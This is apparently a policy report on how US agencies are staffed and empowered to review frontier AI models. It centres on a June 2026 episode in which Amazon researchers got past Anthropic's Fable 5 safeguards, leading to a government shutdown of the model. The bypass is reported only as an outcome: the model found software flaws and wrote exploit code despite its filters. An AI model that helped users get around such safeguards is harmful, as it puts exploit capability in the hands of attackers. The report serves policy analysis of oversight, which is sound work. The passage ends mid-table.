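The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to help protect AI systems that matter to national security, including those of American companies. The center's headcount and budget are not public, and the government publishes only combined spending totals for its intelligence agencies. The center could have 20 people or several hundred, so any claim that the NSA has the most AI expertise in government is a guess. The NSA is clearly skilled at hacking, which is the skill it needs to judge covered frontier models.

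Some evidence indicates that AI companies take the NSA seriously. Axios reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, when only about 40 organizations had access. According to IFP, CISA still had no access weeks after the release. The NSA was apparently using the model even though Hegseth, who oversees the agency, had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This suggests that technical usefulness can outweigh a formal dispute, at least for a spy agency.

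The rest of the Defense Department has more money to spend on AI companies than any other candidate. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, as much as twenty times CAISI's annual appropriation. Those contracts pay for using AI, as do the agreements that put eight companies' systems on classified networks in May 2026. They give the department working relationships with the companies and some knowledge of how the models fail, but not a staff of safety evaluators.

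The Defense Department has surprisingly little classified computing power. In 2025, Central Command, which runs US military operations in the Middle East, obtained 28 advanced Nvidia chips for classified work. Its chief data officer said he knew of nobody else in the department with as much on a classified network, according to the America First Policy Institute. That was one official's impression, and the department has presumably added capacity since. But it could not have moved a frontier developer's work onto its own secure machines that year, which makes a quick military takeover less plausible.

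### CISA after the cuts

CISA would be the first to hear from hospitals or power companies under attack, and it has lost more people than any other candidate. It had roughly 3,400 employees when Trump returned to office in January 2025. MeriTalk reported that it had nearly 1,000 fewer by the time of the 2027 budget request, which would leave about 2,400. The administration then proposed cutting another $707 million, saying the agency had focused more on censorship than on protecting critical systems. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the cut reckless at a time of tension with Iran and China, according to Government Executive (2026).

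Trump's June order gave CISA more work, although the agency has shrunk. Congress could reject the proposed cut, and would very likely do so after a major cyberattack, but new money would not immediately bring back the people who left. CISA is also strongest at defending networks, and it would need staff with different skills to evaluate AI models.

| Agency | Money | People | Computing for AI | Secure work | Agreements with AI companies |
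|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce (CAISSI) | $10 million for 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | 20 to 30 full-time | Small | Leads unclassified tests only | Testing: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| Energy | Laboratory budgets, including the Genesis Mission | Tens of thousands at 17 laboratories; few evaluate commercial models | Major supercomputers; 100,000-chip Solstice planned | Extensive; has tested models for nuclear risks | Genesis Mission agreements with 24 organizations |
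| NSA | Secret | Secret | Secret | Extensive | Reported use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview |
| Defense | Contracts worth up to $200 million each with four companies in 2025 | Specialist AI office | Large overall, but scarce on classified networks in 2025 | Extensive | Eight companies on classified networks |
| Homeland Security (CISA) | $707 million cut proposed for 2027 | About 2,400, down from about 3,400 | No large AI system known | Some classified work | Member of the TRAINS taskforce, through which it can join tests |

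BIS does not appear in the table because it has no AI testing staff to compare.

### How many evaluators a mandatory review would need

Suppose that after a disaster Congress required the government to review every major AI model before release. Any estimate of the staff it would need depends on the assumptions below, several of which are rough guesses.

 

1. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) each release five major models a year, which makes 30 reviews.
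2. Each review takes six weeks. Four are for testing, about as long as the early access that Trump's June order asks companies to offer, and two are for preparation and writing up.
3. Each review needs ten people. Four test the model's hacking ability, three test its knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and three test how it behaves when acting on its own and how easily users can defeat its safeguards.
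4. Ten people for six weeks is 60 person-weeks, so 30 reviews take 1,800 person-weeks. An evaluator who works 44 weeks a year can supply 44 of them, so the agency needs 41 evaluators.
5. Another 41 people build and update the tests. This is a cautious figure, since IFP would spend $24.6 million a year on developing tests and standards and $13.7 million on running tests and monitoring the field.
6. One support worker for every eight technical staff, near the middle of IFP's range, adds ten people.

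The total is 92 people, or three to five times CAISI's present staff. At IFP's rate of about $350,000 a year per person, plus its allowances for overhead, contractors and computing, they would cost about $42 million a year. Even if CAISI filled all 34 posts in the 2027 request, it would have at most 64 employees, and some would have to keep working on Chinese models and voluntary standards.

The number of staff needed depends heavily on how thorough the reviews are. If five people spent three weeks on each model, the agency would need only about ten evaluators, ten test builders and a few support staff. CAISI is roughly that size now, and it had done more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which suggests that it can work at about this pace. But those evaluations were voluntary and had no legal consequences. A company that lost months of sales because of a mandatory review would probably sue,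 and the agency would need evidence that could hold up in court.

Releases also tend to come in bunches, because companies respond to one another. The 41 evaluators could form four teams, enough for the three or four reviews under way on average. If all six companies finished a model in the same month, two would have to wait, or the agency would have to reassign people who were building tests. Waiting companies would complain to the White House, and officials would be tempted to shorten the reviews.

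No single agency could supply the 41 evaluators within a few months, but several together might. About 16 would be hacking specialists, whom the NSA and CISA employ. The Energy Department's laboratories could provide most of the 12 or so weapons experts, and CAISI could cover the remaining 12, although that would take up about half its staff. Agencies can lend employees to one another, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets them borrow people temporarily from universities, nonprofits and some federally funded research centers.

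CAISSI also has research agreements with private testing groups, including METR, which studies what AI systems can do on their own, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Britain's institute could share results too. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in their 2026 models and credited CAISSI with none.

Staff would be harder to borrow after a cyberattack, because the NSA and CISA would want their best hackers for the emergency. If Commerce were in charge of reviews, it would have to compete with them for those people, and would probably lose unless the White House intervened.

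### Why hiring is hard

The technical posts in NIST's 2027 budget request pay between about $144,000 and $169,000 a year. According to the America First Policy Institute, the ordinary federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, bonuses could raise the total to at most $250,600, and the median pay of software engineers at AI companies is above $500,000. The federal personnel office can approve higher salaries for critical posts, and the Pentagon can hire a limited number of experts outside the normal pay ranges. Civilian agencies such as Commerce lack the Pentagon's authority, and the institute wants Congress to extend it to AI experts across the government.

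Besides accepting lower pay, new officials can be forced by conflict-of-interest rules to sell their shares in the companies they would oversee. For someone at a fast-growing AI company, those shares may be worth more than many years of government pay. Kratsios told the House that the center should recruit people for "tours of duty" instead of whole careers. That would bring in current knowledge, but evaluators would expect to return to the industry they were judging.

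Security clearances slow hiring further. A top secret clearance usually takes more than six months and normally requires US citizenship, and the America First Policy Institute says that most staff at AI developers are foreign nationals. An agency that began recruiting after a disaster might therefore have few new people cleared for classified tests for at least six months. This favors the NSA, Defense and Energy, whose staff already hold clearances, in any incident that involves weapons or a foreign government.

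Agencies can already hire faster for technical AI jobs by skipping the usual competitive process, under an authority that runs through 2028. The personnel office also plans to place 1,000 technologists in agencies for one or two years through the Tech Force, a program it announced in December 2025. The program drew 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. The office expects to send 30 to 40 people to most large agencies, so Lutnick could more than double CAISI's staff by assigning the Commerce Department's whole share there. Few of them are likely to have tested a frontier model before.

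Most people who have evaluated frontier models learned how at frontier companies, and Burns's four days as director are a warning to them. If recruits can lose the job because they worked for a company the White House dislikes, the government will have trouble hiring evaluators who understand that company's models, whichever agency is in charge.

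## The June 2026 shutdown of two Anthropic models

On a Thursday in June 2026, government officials learned that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, and they had about a day to decide how to respond. By Friday night the company had switched off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Nobody reported any harm. The episode is still the closest thing to a real test of how the agencies would respond to a major AI incident, because officials had to act with the laws and staff they already had.

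### From the launch to the letter

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations, which use it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a program called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the public version, with automated filters that block requests for help with hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the staff working on those safeguards in the month before the launch. The US government helped test them, and a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government also approved the release.

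Some officials were uneasy and had considered export controls before anyone told them about a bypass. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organizations due to receive Mythos, won its approval, and later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reported that officials considered export controls then, but held off after Anthropic cut the firm's access. The NSA was still pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

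The warning came from Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Bessent, and he did so that day. He also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. It is unclear whether the warning was unprompted. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, noted that a source had told Politico the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

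On Friday, June 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent hours on the phone with senior officials, who wanted him to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He argued that the bypass was narrow. A source on Anthropic's side said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model. Then, at Trump's direction, Lutnick called to warn Amodei that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a license for any foreign person to use either model.

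Amodei called back that night after realizing that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Both models were down by 10 p.m. If the official's account is right, Commerce chose a licensing rule because it would force a shutdown.

### Eighteen days of talks and retesting

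On Saturday, Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, held calls with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its policy chief. Quartz (2026) reported that the company also sent three senior technical staff to Washington, including its head of safeguards. On Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order, arguing that it had taken the best models away from the people defending computer networks. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled.

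The two sides disagreed about what would count as a fix. Press accounts said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts think is impossible for any current model. Anthropic instead trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, the US official told Axios, but the NSA and Commerce's testing center, then still named CAISI, judged its changes inadequate, and Anthropic made further changes. Agency heads then gave their approval one after another.

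In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and to its own foreign employees, but left Fable 5 under restriction. Although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, the government could vet a short list of organizations that defend critical infrastructure, but not the general public. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a BIS evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong users. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

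Anthropic restored access the next day. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work beside federal evaluators, computing power for the evaluators' tests and quick notice of serious safeguard bypasses. These promises are voluntary, but Anthropic made them under a halt that the government could repeat. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

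### Who decided

Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed both letters, the first without any interagency review. But Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump personally authorized the restriction and chose Lutnick to coordinate the response, and Axios' account of the Friday phone call agrees. Commerce's statutory authority let Lutnick carry out the President's decision within hours.

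According to Axios, Transformer and Quartz, the main participants had these roles:

| Official or office | Reported part in the episode | Legal power used |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Authorized the order and chose Lutnick to coordinate | Acted through Commerce |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Called Amodei, signed the letters, led the talks | Export licensing |
| Scott Bessent, treasury secretary | Received Jassy's warning, later pressed for the models' return | None |
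| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Reopened contact with Anthropic, pressed for the models' return | None |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | Joined the calls and technical talks | None |
| NSA | Sought controls before the launch, rejected the first fixes | None |
| CAISI | Tested the model, held technical meetings, rejected the first fixes | None |

Bessent's prominence is the most surprising part, because the Treasury does not oversee AI testing. He had taken the lead on Anthropic's models in the spring because hackers using them might threaten the banking system, and business leaders trusted him. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described a clash between him and Cairncross, whose job as national cyber director seems to cover this kind of problem. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross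 had not shown enough urgency.

The affair raised Lutnick's standing. Colleagues had reportedly doubted that he understood his department's jurisdiction well, but the letter put him back at the center of AI policy. Meanwhile, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, argued for terms friendlier to the industry.

Most of this account comes from unnamed officials and aides with a stake in how they look, and even simple points are in dispute. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that Amodei took a hands-off role in the talks, which reduced friction, but a source told Axios that he never stepped aside. The claim that Trump approved the order is better supported, because two news organizations reported it and it fits the speed of the decision.

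Technical experts joined the response late. According to Politico, as cited by Transformer, the seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded were Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, Kessler and three White House aides. None came from CAISI or the NSA. CAISI's tests days before the shutdown seem to have had little influence on the decision.

Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a different account at a House hearing on July 14. He declined to confirm that Jassy had raised the alarm. According to S&P Global, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When pressed on whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to another part of Commerce, CAISI.

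The two versions can be partly reconciled. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it learned of the problem, so the phone call may have prompted tests that then confirmed the finding. But the government had about a day to run them, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers considered even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in publicizing that opinion, but if its account is accurate, Commerce halted a model whose defenses had impressed its own experts. Outsiders can't check, because the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments that same month, according to Transformer.

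CAISI's experts seem to have had little say over the halt but some say over the release. CAISI's assessment of the first fixes, together with the NSA's, kept the models offline longer. This difference in influence is roughly what one would expect, since officials can order a halt quickly but need evidence to defend lifting it.

The Departments of Energy and Homeland Security do not appear on Politico's list or among the offices Anthropic names as its government partners in the ten weeks to June 30. Some of their officials may have been among the agency heads who approved the fixes, but neither department had a leading role. Hegseth commented but was not directly involved.

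Congress had an even smaller role. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked who had evaluated the models, whether rival models had the same abilities, and who in the administration could restore access. They requested answers by June 26, the day Lutnick approved the partial release.

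### Two accounts of the same Friday

Anthropic said that night, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the bypass had exposed a few minor flaws that were already public and that other companies' models could also find. It argued that a standard requiring recalls over such findings would stop every new frontier model. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process that Congress had written into law.

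Its later tests supported the technical part. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

The government's version came mainly from David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House. He wrote that a trusted partner had found the bypass, that officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that they reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quoted a senior official who also blamed the company's reaction. Officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation, whereas the source close to Anthropic said the ultimatum came without warning. Both accounts could be true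 if the officials were referring to phone calls that Friday and the source to the weeks since testing began.

Officials were less consistent about the danger. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military spies in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already done so. Anthropic said the White House never raised this with the company. Another official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps in a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic could do nothing to meet that condition. An official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After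 Sweeping US Order*, 2026), but six days after the shutdown the government still had not officially explained it, according to Duncan.

Much of the disagreement is about how to judge the bypass. Anthropic judged it by the little that Amazon's researchers had got out of the model. At least some officials judged it by what the model could do if the safeguards failed more broadly. One official told Axios that rival models did not pose the same risk because none had reached Mythos's level of ability. On that view, it hardly matters that weaker models can find the same minor flaws.

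But the government then accepted a filter aimed at Amazon's technique, even though Anthropic had said from the start that some future bypass was likely. Either officials had come to share the company's view of the risk, or they still disagreed but accepted the filter because of the new promises and the pressure to end the shutdown.

### Whether the order was retaliation

The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, had called Amodei "a liar" on social media. Two days after the shutdown, according to Fortune (2026), Hegseth celebrated expelling the company from his department, writing, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." Rozenshtein added that the government reportedly planned no similar controls on models with comparable hacking ability. The courts later split on whether the blacklisting was itself retaliation.

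Other facts count against retaliation as the motive. Amazon, which raised the alarm, stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. The NSA wanted export controls because of the Korean telecommunications firm, a concern with no obvious link to the Pentagon contract. Bessent and Wiles, who helped steer the response, had spent the spring repairing relations with the company. The order ended after 18 days, following a technical fix, while the Pentagon's designation was still in force in November. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, but he was not a neutral witness, having accused Anthropic of scaremongering for months.

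The comparison with OpenAI is the most useful evidence because OpenAI also had a powerful new model ready in the same month. On June 26, at the administration's request, it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. So the government did not single out Anthropic for scrutiny, but it made a request of OpenAI before its launch and threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties after its own. OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused, though, so its cooperation doesn't prove that officials would have been gentler with it from the start.

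Dean Ball, a policy expert who served briefly in the Trump administration, said at the time that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" or extreme hawkishness, according to Nolan. Given the later evidence, officials most likely had a real security worry and handled it more harshly because the company was Anthropic. Months of hostility would explain why they distrusted Amodei's assurances and gave him so little time. If so, the form of control a company faces after a shock may depend partly on its relationship with the White House, whichever agency signs the order.

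### If people had been hurt

A president could use the same export power after a disaster, because it needs no new money or staff, and no consent from another department. Kessler described the episode as a step toward government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Asked whether public rules would follow, he said, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026).

The reopening is a much worse guide to what would happen after a major incident. In June, cybersecurity experts, foreign governments, customers and two of the President's closest advisers all wanted the models back, and no bereaved families opposed them. After a fatal incident, few officials would want to be responsible for approving the models' return. A halt could last for months, long enough for a court to rule on whether the order was lawful. Commerce would then need either a stronger legal basis or an act of Congress.

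Officials also knew which model to shut off, had a demonstration of the problem, and were dealing with a company that complied within five hours and flew its engineers to Washington. After a cyberattack on hospitals, officials might have none of these advantages. Investigators could take weeks to establish whether an AI model was involved and whose it was, and a license letter would not stop attackers from using a model they had stolen or downloaded. A company facing criminal charges might also respond through its lawyers rather than send engineers to help.

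After a disaster, someone would also have to restore power, treat the injured and find those responsible. Nobody needed the Federal Emergency Management Agency, CISA or the FBI for such work in June, so their absence then is weak evidence that they would stay in the background after a disaster. A letter from four members of Congress about an 18-day interruption is also weak evidence of how the full Congress would respond to a mass-casualty attack. After September 11, Congress granted new powers over private companies.

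The shutdown may even have made companies less likely to give the government early warning of flaws. Officials learned of the bypass from Amazon, whose employees were soon joking that the company had "snitched". Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company that finds a similar flaw might tell only the developer, and if the developer didn't fix it, the White House might first hear of the problem from the victims.

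## How the White House divided AI oversight in 2026

Ten days before Lutnick's letter took Anthropic's models offline, Trump signed an executive order that put other officials in charge of frontier models and gave Commerce only an advisory role. More documents followed: a national security memorandum three days later, a framework for reviewing models in August, an accord with six companies in September and the charter of a White House task force in October. These documents are the best evidence of which officials Trump trusts with AI, since he was free to choose among them and was not responding to a disaster. They are weaker evidence of who does the work, because Commerce was managing the model reviews by October, according to Axios.

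### The June 2 order

In Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, Trump assigned tasks on frontier models jointly to the treasury secretary, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA director), and the homeland security secretary (acting through the CISA director). They had 60 days, until August 1, to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models.

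The three also had to consult the national cyber director (on behalf of the White House chief of staff), the President's science adviser, and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. CAISI's experts could therefore advise through NIST, but Trump did not put them in charge of anything, and he did not mention BIS.

Even NIST's advisory role came late. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the Washington lobbying firm BGR compared the signed order with a rejected draft from May and found that the White House added the commerce secretary to the consultations only after that draft. The draft would also have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the order Trump signed set 30.

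Under the signed order, a model becomes a covered frontier model, and the government gets to see it early, in these steps:

1. A developer with a model still in development can ask the government whether it qualifies.
2. Officials use the classified process to assess the model's hacking ability.
3. The NSA director decides whether the model crosses the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other Defense Department officials. Nobody from the Treasury or Commerce is on that list.
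4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, and Trump set no waiting period between then and a public release. The order also has no instructions for officials if testers find something alarming on day 29. They can tell the developer, which can release the model anyway. Of the five forms of control, this arrangement provides only testing, which requires the company's consent.

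The threshold also measures only hacking ability. A model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service saw the order as continuing a shift away from AI safety, meaning keeping models in line with human values, and toward security against outside threats. It also warned that the arrangement would leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short to find problems. Collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could also attract hackers.

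Trump added that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory license. Lutnick's letter of June 12 probably didn't breach the order, because that sentence limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 preserves any authority that a law already gives a department, and Commerce already had the Export Control Reform Act. Companies that had read the order as a promise not to license their models had read too much into it.

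In the same order, Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian agencies' networks, and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws was due in the same 30 days. It was supposed to collect reports of flaws, keep companies from duplicating each other's searches, confirm that the flaws were real and decide which to fix first.

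In mid-July the administration announced a group with much the same purpose, which brings AI developers together with operators of essential services. In Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said that developers of open-source models were taking part but did not name any companies. Trump's order had made Cairncross a consultant to the Treasury on this work. His explaining the group to the press may mean he had regained some of the influence he had lost to Bessent, though one announcement is weak evidence.

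### The June 5 memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He addressed it to 15 officials, including the secretaries of state, the treasury, defense, energy and homeland security, but not the commerce secretary.

The memorandum covers AI that the military, the spy agencies and other national security offices buy or build, and does not regulate what companies sell to the public. It replaced a Biden memorandum on the same subject. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

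The **Defense Department** received the most assignments. Trump gave it 120 days to change its purchasing so that it can quickly bring in the most advanced models from more than one company, and 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. He also told national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

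The White House seems to have written those passages with Anthropic in mind. They reflect a fear that a supplier might switch off a model mid-operation, the same fear that later persuaded the appeals court majority. But the memorandum allows exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as testing and sharing intelligence about threats. An agency could therefore blacklist a company as a supplier and keep evaluating its models, which would matter if one of those models caused a disaster.

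The **Department of Energy** is to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission and help plan new high-security computing facilities and an AI test range. Both depend on money from Congress. The June 2 order does not mention the department, so Trump has treated it as a builder and protector of AI.

**The director of national intelligence** is to collect and analyze intelligence on foreign AI, and shares with Defense the duty to set rules for spy agencies' AI. These duties, assigned in June, are mostly about watching other countries. They went to the office and not to Jay Clayton personally, since he was still at his Senate confirmation hearing on July 15, as a photograph in the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) shows. The far larger domestic role added in October seems to belong to Clayton.

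**The NSA** gained a second testing job in addition to its decisions on covered frontier models. Its director and the director of national intelligence had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, also joined the Defense and Energy departments and the director of national intelligence in forming partnerships with willing companies. The partners may share intelligence, attack each other's models in exercises, vet employees and protect data centers. This gives the government tests and relationships with AI companies that do not depend on the Commerce Department.

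Trump told the federal personnel office to start building an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government who could help when needed. If it works, the reserve would ease the shortage of evaluators that any agency would face after a disaster. The personnel office, working with Homeland Security, would control the list of names. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", covering everything from preparation to recovery, but the phrase appears nowhere else in the public text. The drafters may have cut a passage and forgotten to remove the definition, or the plan for responding to an AI incident may be in the classified annex, which was due in early September.

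### The unpublished August framework

The voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June was reportedly finished in early August, but the administration did not release it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still secret in October, and that outsiders could not tell which models it covers, who has access to the text, or whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. The last point could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests American models.

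Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, had already argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary in name only. He wrote that the government now decided what standards a powerful model must meet, who could use it early and when the company could release it to the public, and that these steps together amounted to licensing even though no single one did.

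The strongest evidence for this is OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, because the company had broken no rule and Commerce had sent it no letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limit "bad news" and said the company was trying to reach general release as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI had waited 12 days for officials' approval to release a finished product broadly, before the framework existed.

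People with quite different politics reached the same conclusion as Conner. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-center think tank, called the June order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its writer had predicted this when Trump signed the order and thought the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had confirmed it. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the White House had hired none of the experts it needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

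The August framework is arguably not a licensing system, because a company can legally release a model without following it. Just Security pointed out that Trump cited no specific statute in the June order, and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to build a permit system on it.

But that objection concerns whether the system would survive a lawsuit, and so far no developer has tested that in court. As long as companies remember the June shutdown, the government has something close to a power to approve releases by those that most want to stay on good terms with it. It has much less power over a company that would rather sue, or one that has already published its model for anyone to download.

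Conner accepted that the executive branch may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that another administration might have acted similarly against Anthropic's. But he wanted Congress to grant that power openly, for a limited time and with access to the courts. After a disaster, a president who wanted to keep control would have an incentive to avoid those conditions. The August framework would let officials tighten their demands on the companies the same day, without publishing anything or asking Congress.

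### Who runs the reviews

On paper, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA designed the review system, and the NSA director decides which models it covers. But *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) cites sources who say Commerce manages the reviews in practice. By early October, the government had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict. The NSA could decide that a model crosses the hacking threshold while Commerce receives the model, schedules the tests and deals with the company. Curi's sources did not say how the agencies divide the work, or whether CAISI or Lutnick's own office is responsible for the reviews. This matters because in June the testers advised, while Lutnick and the White House made the decisions.

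The June order left Commerce with two advantages. CAISI had testing agreements with five developers, so companies already knew whom to call and had settled questions such as confidentiality. Commerce could also punish a company that refused to cooperate, which the NSA, despite its better hackers, could not do itself.

So the President's June order was a poor predictor of which agency would do the work, even within four months and without an emergency. Anyone reading only the order would have expected the NSA or the Treasury to do it. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter called this way of governing a "shadow AI policy" made of interventions in particular cases without clear rules.

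Curi reports that Bessent and Wiles quietly encouraged some oversight, including the reviews, while David Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, worried that new regulation would slow development or reduce competition for the leading companies. In October Trump put Michael in charge of a large part of the work.

### The September Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, with Elon Musk signing for SpaceX. The accord is one page long, has no penalties and originally had no deadlines (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump has called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the event but declined to sign.

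The Accord's signatories differ from the companies that have testing agreements with the government. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISSI but has not signed the Accord. Neither has Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass that led to the June shutdown. Meta and Nvidia signed, but neither was among the five developers whose testing agreements Commerce had announced by May. The White House therefore could not accuse Microsoft of breaking the Accord if a disaster involved one of its models, and Commerce might have no earlier tests to consult if the model were Meta's.

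The dates came on December 3, after the companies met with the task force. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a plan for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, each should have minimum standards in place and "aim" to convene an independent board committee to review compliance, according to Stan. If a disaster happened in mid-January 2027, the companies would therefore have newly hired auditors and, very likely, no finished audits.

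Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director, believes this kind of self-policing has more force than it seems. He and other officials told Curi that outside audits and reports to company boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to ordinary government oversight. This is plausible for concealment, since a company that hid a damning audit from its investors could face lawsuits and federal charges. But securities law protects investors, so a company that told them about the audit and released the model anyway would probably not violate it, and people harmed by the model would have to rely on some other law.

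### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on October 4, the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Stan noted that the task force has no statutory authority and no budget.

Clayton, Michael, Kupor and Ferguson are a surprising choice to lead it, because Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross and the NSA handled the Anthropic affair in June and were all left out. Homeland Security and Energy have no one among the four either. Trump may have wanted people who had not taken sides in the disputes of the spring and summer, although Michael had been one of Anthropic's loudest critics.

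According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15, which started a 120-day term. The term therefore ends on February 12, 2027. The members asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, an outside panel, to study the risks of AI in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and what they called "model control and accountability". This is much broader than the June order, which concerned only hacking. Clayton said that Sacks would lead the study.

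Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) gives the rest of the division of labor:

| Official | Regular job | Task |
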